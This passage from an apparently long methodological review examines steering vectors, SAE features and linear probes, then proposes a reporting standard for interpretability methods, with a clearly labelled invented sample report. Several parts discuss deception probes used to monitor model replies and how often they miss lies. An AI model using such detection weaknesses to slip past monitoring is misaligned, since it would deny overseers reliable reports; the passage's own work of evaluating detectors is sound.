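Some of these measurements depend on a language model as judge. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *SWORDBENCH* by studying image classifiers, for which the correct answers are known. They removed a concept's direction from images that did not contain the concept and checked whether classification got worse. Linear support vector machines, a kind of probe, separated the concepts best, but removing their directions still made classification somewhat worse, often more so than removing SAE directions. Unreliable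 judges therefore do not explain all the side effects.

### Do steering vectors match SAE features?

The linear representation hypothesis is the common assumption in this field that models represent concepts as directions. If it holds and steering vectors capture those directions, a concept's steering vector should resemble its SAE feature. Shukla (2026), in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested this with 950 concepts from AxBench and a set on computer security, using four steering methods at five layers of Gemma 2 2B.

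He decomposed each steering vector into SAE features and checked whether the feature for the concept was among the top 20. In every combination of method and layer, this happened for at most 0.4% of the concepts, or about four out of 950. In an SAE with 16,384 features, a common size for this model, 20 features picked at random would include the right one 0.12% of the time. After correcting for the 20 combinations tested, the best result is too close to chance to count as evidence of a match.

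Vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's behaviour most, but were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts. Vectors computed directly from activations seemed to match some features, but those features mostly concerned formatting and syntax.

Wrong SAE labels could explain part of this. If a feature labelled "rental services" responds to something else, a good vector for rental services need not contain it. Labels in this model can be badly wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined 40 features that had seemed to represent reasoning in Gemma 2 2B and found that none did. It confidently attributed 36 of them to confounders such as formal sentence structure.

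But incorrect labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If only a quarter of the labels were right, but every steering vector contained the correct feature, the recovery rate would still be about 25%. In AxBench, labelled features also detected their concepts better than chance, so at least some of the labels must be informative.

The decomposition itself may be a larger problem. Mayne et al., in *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?*, give two reasons why it can mislead. An SAE learns from ordinary activations, but a steering vector is usually a difference between activations and looks quite unlike them. A steering vector can also point away from a feature, but an SAE's feature values are never negative. If v = p − q, where p and q are feature directions, the SAE cannot express −q.

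Other ways of decomposing a vector may work better. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports finding several abstract refusal features in the small model Phi-3 Mini and steering with combinations of them. The result covers selected behaviours, so we can't infer from it how many of Shukla's 950 concepts would match.

A vector can also contain the right direction along with a large component that has no effect. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that vectors kept 95% to 100% of their effect after changes at right angles to the original direction. In the letter effect that Gao and colleagues found, for example, most of the vector's length contributed almost nothing. The features with the largest values in such a vector may not be the ones that produce the effect.

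Shukla's result is therefore good evidence that steering vectors and labelled SAE features are not interchangeable. It is weaker evidence that steering vectors do not represent concepts, because the SAE feature is the standard of comparison. SAE features vary between training runs, and labelled ones often steer poorly, so the mismatch could come from the vectors, the SAE or both.

### One vector, four tasks

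Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, instead looked for counterexamples to two ideas that often accompany the hypothesis: that a longer vector means more of the same concept, and that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

In the first experiment, he used gradient descent to learn a single direction v and four strengths, so that multiplying v by each strength steers the model towards a different task, such as writing with a negative sentiment. If strength only controlled how much of a concept is present, the four strengths would produce four degrees of the same behaviour. In the second experiment, he learned two vectors that each steer towards their own task, while their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

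Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately. A vector has thousands of entries, and the later layers of a model are non-linear, which leaves enough freedom to satisfy a few such conditions. The experiments prove that such vectors exist but not that they are common, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly. He rejects the objection that his vectors are unnatural, because he sees no reason to call an average of activations more natural than a vector learned by gradient descent.

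Because these vectors exist, successful steering at one strength does not show that the direction represents the target concept at other strengths. Two vectors that work separately also need to be tested together before anyone combines them.

Raj found a milder problem with ordinary CAA vectors. He steered towards one behaviour and measured the effect on another, 1,176 times. The similarity between the two behaviours' vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with that effect. Similarity therefore gives some indication of how steering with a vector will affect other behaviours, but not enough to replace testing it.

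### What a successful linear probe proves

If a linear probe can read a concept from a model's activations, researchers often conclude that the model represents the concept as a direction. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, October 2026) showed that this test is too easy to pass.

An untrained network, with random weights, computes many different non-linear combinations of its input. If there are enough of them, some weighted sum will approximate almost any smooth property of the input. The researchers showed this with artificial data generated from two known numbers. Once an untrained network had about 100 outputs, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly, just as it could from a trained network.

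They therefore proposed also running the prediction in reverse, from the known properties z to the activations f:

R²(reverse) = 1 − (variance of f that z does not predict) / (total variance of f)

With 1,024 outputs, this was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for one trained without weight decay, which penalises large weights, and 0.99 for one trained with it. The ordinary probe was perfect in all three cases. Two further tests check whether the properties account for the directions in which the activations vary most, and whether a probe works on another kind of data. Six real image models had more structure than a random network but much less than an ideal linear one.

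The reverse test is too strict for most concepts in language models. If an activation contained 1,000 independent, equally strong concepts, each with its own perfect direction, any one of them would explain only 0.1% of the variance. A low score for honesty would therefore not show that honesty lacks a direction. Kutluozen and colleagues partly address this by dividing the score by the highest value possible for the model, but the strongest direction in a language model may have nothing to do with the concept being tested.

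Their basic argument still applies to language models. A probe's accuracy shows that information is available, but that information may come straight from the prompt, as in Jayabahu's game with a secret number. Training the same probe on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the accuracy doesn't depend on what the model learned.

### When the replication is wrong

A re-test can also make a method look worse than it is. If Davarmanesh and colleagues had tried only the original token on the 512 concepts, their negative result would have been large and carefully counted, but misleading.

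Copying a setting from another model is an easy way to make this mistake. Raj found that CAA worked best at layers 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2 but at layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen 2.5.

Steering strengths do not transfer between models either. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the feature directions in Gemma Scope all have length 1, while those in the Llama SAE it used do not all have length 1. A strength of 10 changes the activation by 10 units if the direction has length 1, but only 5 if it has length 0.5. Raj instead reports the length of the added vector as a share of the activation's typical length, which makes strengths easier to compare.

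Poor training has the same effect as a poor setting, as happened with the trained steering vector in AxBench. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compared training objectives on AxBench's concepts and found that a new objective consistently outperformed the usual one for three types of intervention.

Sometimes the estimated direction is too noisy to support a claim about the model. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) estimated directions for the same concepts from two separate halves of the data. Agreement between the two estimates was about 0.97 in seven comparison models but only 0.76 in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the estimated direction from Gemma's activations hardly affected how well a probe could read the concept, while doing the same in GPT-2 lowered the probe's score from 0.995 to 0.64. The paper withdrew an earlier explanation based on Gemma's architecture because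 the directions were too unstable to support it. Gemma 2 2B is also one of the main models in AxBench and SteerScope and the only one in Shukla's study, so noisy directions may have contributed to some of their negative results.

Errors in code are harder to notice. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes one precaution, running the evaluation on tiny artificial cases where the right answer is known. A feature that never fires, for example, must have an effect of exactly zero. Reproducing the original number also helps, and it allowed Cooney and colleagues to trace a difference in recall to the threshold rather than to their version of the deception probe.

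The best check on a negative finding is to reproduce the original result first. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed earlier findings in Llama 1 and GPT-J. This makes the failures in other models more convincing, because a broken implementation would probably have failed in Llama 1 and GPT-J too.

It also helps to know whether any probe could have succeeded on the same data. Yoo and Skapars checked this by training new deception probes on the datasets where the original probe had done badly. If the new probes had failed too, the problem might have been the labels or the datasets.

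A failure that persists across layers, strengths and samples of training data is much more likely to be real than one found at a single setting. But a wide search can also overstate success, because the best of many attempts can look good by luck. For the function vectors, only a test on new words could show how much of the gain from searching is real.

Even a real gain does not fully support a claim that a method works for any concept. If each new concept needs its own search over tokens, layers and strengths, the user needs labelled examples to guide that search. In that case, only the method combined with the search has been shown to generalise, and the claim should include the data and compute that both require.

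## What should a paper that claims generality report?

Other teams often had to run new experiments to find out where a method fails. Sometimes the original researchers could have reported the failures from results they already had, such as the effect of steering on each input. A short standard would bring more of these failures to light when a method first appears. A paper that describes a method as general should report:

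1. the false negative rate for each concept and setting, at a threshold fixed before testing, along with the false positive rate
2. concept coverage, with the list of concepts, how the researchers drew it, what counted as success and every failure
3. the share of inputs steered backwards
4. the data used for tuning and the number of settings tried
5. results for simple baselines that received the same amount of tuning
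6. results for random controls
7. results for every model tried
8. side effects on the model's other abilities
9. the code and the individual results, including those of failed experiments

The first item applies to detectors, and the third and eighth apply to steering. The rest apply to both.

### False negatives at a fixed threshold

Many papers on probes report only the AUROC, but a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases at the threshold used in practice.

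Suppose that a probe's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) in each class, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The scores average 0 for negatives and d for positives. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's score is then also normal, with an average of d and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

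AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.95 requires d/√2 = 1.645, so d is 2.33.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 can miss half of all true cases at a false positive rate of 1%. If the scores of positives and negatives are normally distributed with equal variance, that AUROC puts their means 2.33 standard deviations apart. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate is also 2.33 standard deviations above the negatives' mean, so half of the positives fall below it.

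The same calculation gives these false negative rates:

| AUROC | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 43% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 50% | 78% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 17% | 42% |
| 0.999 | 0.3% | 2% | 10% |

Real score distributions can have other shapes, so the AUROC alone doesn't determine the false negative rate. At a 1% false positive rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 misses 25% of positives if their scores vary twice as much as the negatives' scores, and 84% if they vary half as much. On the hardest part of Liars' Bench, one probe with an AUROC of 0.936 caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

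Medical researchers face the same problem with diagnostic tests. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma et al., 2015) lists 30 items that every study of such a test should report. One is the cut-off for a positive result, and whether the researchers fixed it in advance or explored several. Another is a table of the test's results against the true diagnoses, from which readers can calculate the false positive and false negative rates.

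A paper should report both rates because a threshold can behave differently on new data. Checking the false positive rate on new ordinary replies would probably have revealed the threshold error in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe.

Under the standard, a paper should report results separately for each concept and setting, because an average can hide a complete failure. Natarajan and colleagues found that the original instruction-pair probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model tries to convince someone of a lie, but 0.374, worse than chance, on questions that pressure the model to contradict facts it can otherwise state correctly.

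At least one setting should also separate the concept from its most likely confounder. Such a setting would have revealed that many truth probes favour answers that follow instructions. STARD has a similar item, which covers the other conditions found in people without the disease. A test that distinguishes cancer patients from healthy volunteers may still fail to distinguish cancer from a harmless cyst.

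Each rate also needs a confidence interval. If a test contains 50 true cases and the probe catches 30, the estimated recall is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 72%.

### When true cases are rare

The same error rates can be acceptable in one application and useless in another, depending on how common the concept is. Suppose that a company monitors 100,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe with 60% recall and a false positive rate of 1% would produce:

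| | Probe raises an alarm | Probe stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive (100) | 60 | 40 |
| Honest (99,900) | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 60 of the 1,059 alarms, or about 6%, are real. If 10,000 of the responses were deceptive instead, the probe would catch 6,000 of them and raise 900 false alarms, so 87% of the alarms would be real. Many test sets are about half positive, which makes a detector look far more precise than it would be in practice.

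In the first example, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.06% for half of the alarms to be real. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 5,000 honest responses with no false alarms, so a test with a few hundred honest responses is too small.

Whether 999 false alarms are a problem depends on what is done with the flagged responses. A person or a more expensive model might be able to check all 1,059 of them, since they make up only about 1% of the total. But this second check would not include the 40 deceptive responses that the probe missed, so the false negative rate matters more for a first filter. STARD includes an item on a test's intended role, such as triage, so that readers can judge which errors matter most.

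### How much coverage a result supports

Suppose that a steering method works on all 20 concepts in a paper. If its true coverage were only 86%, it would still succeed 20 times in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. The result therefore supports a coverage of about 86% at 95% confidence, and no more. In general, n successes without a failure support a coverage of

0.05^(1/n)

If a method succeeds on all five concepts tested, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its coverage, the share of concepts it works for, is 55%. With ten successes out of ten, the bound is 74%. Supporting a claim of 95% coverage at the same confidence level requires 59 successes without a failure, and supporting 99% requires 299. With two failures among 20 concepts, the bound is about 72%.

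This assumes that the researchers drew the concepts at random from a longer list. If they tried 40 concepts and published the 20 that worked, the true coverage might be 50%, and the calculation would be meaningless. Wehner and colleagues describe this kind of survivorship bias in papers that propose a new steering method, which rarely show concepts on which the method fails. More neutral evaluations often find some.

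A larger list of concepts does not solve the problem if it comes from an unrepresentative source. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a checklist for science that relies on machine learning, warns that a bigger sample from such a source narrows the confidence interval without reducing the bias. AxBench has 500 concepts, but Wehner and colleagues point out that nearly all of them are narrow topics that a text may or may not contain. A method could work on all of them and still fail on a concept such as honesty.

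If a paper's concept list has several classes, the paper should report coverage for each class. For example, the universal steering method's overall average with the original token did not show the large gap between moods and fears.

The paper also needs a success criterion that matches how people would use the method. For steering, this could be that a single strength works on at least 80% of new prompts. Under such a criterion, a question would not have counted as a success just because one of six to ten strengths worked.

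Studies that follow the STARD guidelines include a diagram of how many patients entered the study, how many dropped out at each step and why. A paper on steering could do the same for concepts. In Jørgensen and Hansen's study, a diagram that began with every tag would have made it easy to see that the good average did not apply to an arbitrary tag.

### The remaining items

A paper that claims generality should report the share of inputs that steering moves the wrong way. Reporting this from the start would have shown that contrastive activation addition does so for about a third of inputs. A histogram of the effects is better still, since a small shift the wrong way matters less than a large one.

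Tuning settings on data separate from the test set would have made several results more reliable. For example, the best function vector scores in *Steering off Course* came from a search on the test words. A paper should also report how many settings it searched, because a user with a new concept may have to repeat the whole search.

A baseline is informative only if it gets the same data and care as the new method. A fair comparison with an ordinary linear probe would have shown early on that probes built from sparse autoencoder features add little when labels are available.

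The simplest random control for steering is a random vector with the same norm as the steering vector. For a sparse autoencoder, it is an autoencoder with random directions. This control would have shown that sparse probing is a weak measure of what the autoencoder has learned.

Reporting results for every model would have shown that DoLa works well in the first Llama models and hardly at all in most others. Wehner and colleagues found that most experiments in the field use models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, so a claim about language models in general also needs results from larger ones. They also found that only 35% of papers report how steering changes a model's other capabilities.

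Released code can reveal errors that a written description hides, such as the one in the deception probe's threshold.

### What existing checklists cover

Most of these items have precedents. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adds or changes 18 items to adapt STARD to AI. The new version covers how an external test set differs from the training data, and whether the data resemble the population in which the test will be used.

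NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a 16-item checklist with every submission. The first item is whether a paper's claims match its results, including "how much the results can be expected to generalize". That is the right question, but authors can answer it with a yes and a one-sentence justification.

The 32-item REFORMS checklist requires researchers to name the population their claim is about and explain why their data represent it. Kapoor and colleagues note that an earlier NeurIPS checklist had no such item, because research on methods often aims to improve a benchmark score. They wrote REFORMS for scientific claims about the world, but it fits representation engineering well if the "population" includes concepts and models.

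| Proposed item | STARD 2015 | NeurIPS 2026 | REFORMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives at a fixed threshold | Yes | No | Choice of metrics only |
| Coverage | Selection of patients | In general terms | Population and sampling |
| Inputs steered backwards | No | No | No |
| Separate data for tuning | Cut-offs only | Method of choosing settings | Yes |
| Baselines | No | No | Yes |
| Random controls | No | No | No |
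| Every model tried | No | No | Models trained for the study |
| Side effects | Harm to patients | No | No |
| Code and failures | Study protocol | Code (optional) and computing power spent on failed experiments | Code and limits of the findings |

Existing checklists have improved reporting slightly. After the first version of STARD appeared in 2003, studies reported an average of 1.4 more items, according to Bossuyt and colleagues. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of ultrasound in acute care reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items.

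In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) studied the checklist and code policy that NeurIPS used in 2019. The share of accepted papers with code rose from less than 50% to about 74% in a year. But 36% of submissions marked error bars as not applicable, and only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. The researchers had no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved paper quality.

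These effects may be modest partly because authors can complete a checklist without supplying the information. A completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* leaves blank the entries for sample size, error analysis and availability of code. The nine items above therefore call for numbers and lists wherever possible, so that a reviewer can immediately see if one is missing.

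### Objections

#### Nobody has a list of all concepts

Every coverage figure depends on a partly arbitrary list, so two reasonable lists could give very different figures for the same method.

There is no universal population of concepts, so a paper that claims generality should name the list its concepts came from. This is a stronger objection to the phrase "any concept" than to measuring coverage. Medicine has no universal population of patients either. Bossuyt and colleagues point out that a test's error rates vary with the setting and with how patients came to be tested. Medical researchers therefore describe where their patients came from, and doctors judge whether their own patients are similar.

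Researchers can make their choice of categories less arbitrary by using a list that someone else made for another purpose, such as a library's subject headings. Natarajan and colleagues took their 16 kinds of deception from a taxonomy published in 1991, so the categories were not chosen to suit a probe.

#### The standard costs too much

Most research groups can't test 500 concepts on dozens of models, but a random sample of 60 concepts gives much of the same information. If a method succeeds on 54 of the 60, the result supports a claim of at least 81% coverage. If it succeeds on 450 of 500, that lower bound rises to between 87% and 88%. The larger test takes more than eight times as much computation to raise the bound by about 6 points.

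Running AxBench's steering test on 36 models would take about 300,000 answers per method with 60 concepts, instead of 2.5 million. A group that cannot generate even that many can test one model and limit its claim to that model.

Filling in a checklist also takes authors' time. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* (2026) notes that STARD-AI's length may discourage people from using it, and that AI may change faster than the checklist. *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy* argues that reporting can improve substantially with relatively little effort from authors, reviewers, editors and funders. The small gain after 2003 suggests that this is unlikely unless reviewers and editors enforce the list, and they are more likely to enforce nine items than 40.

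#### Authors will game it

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 responses to a simpler checklist at four natural language processing conferences. It found signs that reporting had improved, and submissions with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted. Submissions with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than this trend would predict, probably because some authors had ticked every box without checking.

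Pineau and colleagues report that reviewers at NeurIPS 2019 could confirm only 71.5% of authors' claims to have submitted code. Some reviewers may have overlooked the code, but the gap is large enough to make unchecked claims unreliable.

Automatic checking can help, although authors can game that too. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah et al., 2024), GPT-4 compared authors' checklist answers with their papers. Over 70% of the authors who answered a survey found it useful. But when the researchers had an AI rewrite the justifications to sound better, GPT-4 became significantly more lenient. Current models are far more capable, and having them recalculate the reported numbers from the released results would be more robust than having them judge the authors' explanations.

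Authors could still get around the proposed standard by choosing an easy list of concepts, setting a low bar for success, or running the experiment before they "fix" the threshold. Publishing a dated list and criterion before the experiment makes this harder, and STARD includes registration for the same reason. Early publication cannot stop someone from secretly running the experiment first. Guarding against that requires an independent replication with new concepts, which is much easier when the original list and code are public.

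#### Exploratory work would suffer

The 2023 paper on activation engineering made steering vectors from just two prompts, so it could not have met this standard. It was still valuable because it gave other researchers a simple idea to test, and a rule that excluded such papers would do more harm than good.

The standard applies only to claims of generality. Researchers can report that a method worked on five concepts, say that it might work on many more, and leave the nine items to later work. The 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines have a category called "Concept & Feasibility" for ideas too broad for one paper to validate. Authors in this category still have to support the claims they make.

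Authors may also worry that reviewers will reject papers that are open about their failures. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to reward authors for honesty about limitations, and under its checklist guidelines, answering "no" to a checklist question is generally not a reason for rejection. It is hard to know how well reviewers follow this advice, and authors have some reason to doubt that they do.

A paper that claims generality should report its own failures, because publishing them separately is unrealistic. NeurIPS has a category for negative results, but it requires a surprising finding with a deeper analysis, and a failed experiment alone is not enough. A list of 15 concepts that a method could not steer would not qualify. If the original paper omits that list, other researchers will probably have to rediscover the failures.

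### An invented sample report

The method, models and results in this example are all invented. The method builds one direction per concept from 100 labelled texts and uses it for both detection and steering.

For detection, a concept counts as covered if its false negative rate is at most 20% and its false positive rate is at most 2%. The researchers set each concept's threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of English chat replies and used it in all settings. "Supported coverage" is the lower bound on coverage at 95% confidence.

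| Setting | Median false negative rate | Worst false negative rate | Average false positive rate | Concepts covered | Supported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 8% | 61% | 1.1% | 52 of 60 | 77% |
| Spanish chat | 15% | 83% | 1.6% | 41 of 60 | 57% |
| English company reports | 34% | 97% | 4.3% | 17 of 60 | 19% |

| Item | Invented report |
|---|---|
| Claim in the abstract | "In four of five models, the method detects most library subjects in English chat. It is unreliable in company reports, and we did not test it on behaviours such as deception." |
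| List of concepts | 60 subject headings, drawn at random from 2,400 in a public library catalogue; list and criteria published before testing; none dropped |
| Failures in English chat | Basketry, canon law, falconry, heraldry, hymns, land surveying, probate, tides |
| Steering | At one strength per concept, at least 80% of 100 new answers moved towards the concept for 33 of 60 concepts (supported coverage 44%) |
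| Inputs steered backwards | Median of 9% per concept; 48% for the worst concept |
| Tuning | 12 combinations of layer and token, and 8 strengths per concept, all compared on separate prompts |
| Baselines | Logistic regression covered 53 concepts in English chat; prompting met the steering criterion for 51 |
| Random controls | Random vectors of the same length met the steering criterion for no concept and moved 49% of inputs backwards |
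| Models | Five models from three developers, with 7 to 70 billion parameters; 52, 55, 50, 53 and 31 concepts covered in English chat; all other results are for the first model |
| Side effects | Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 71% to 64%; needless refusals rose from 2% to 3% |
| Released material | Code, test texts, every steered answer with its rating, and results for two abandoned versions of the method |
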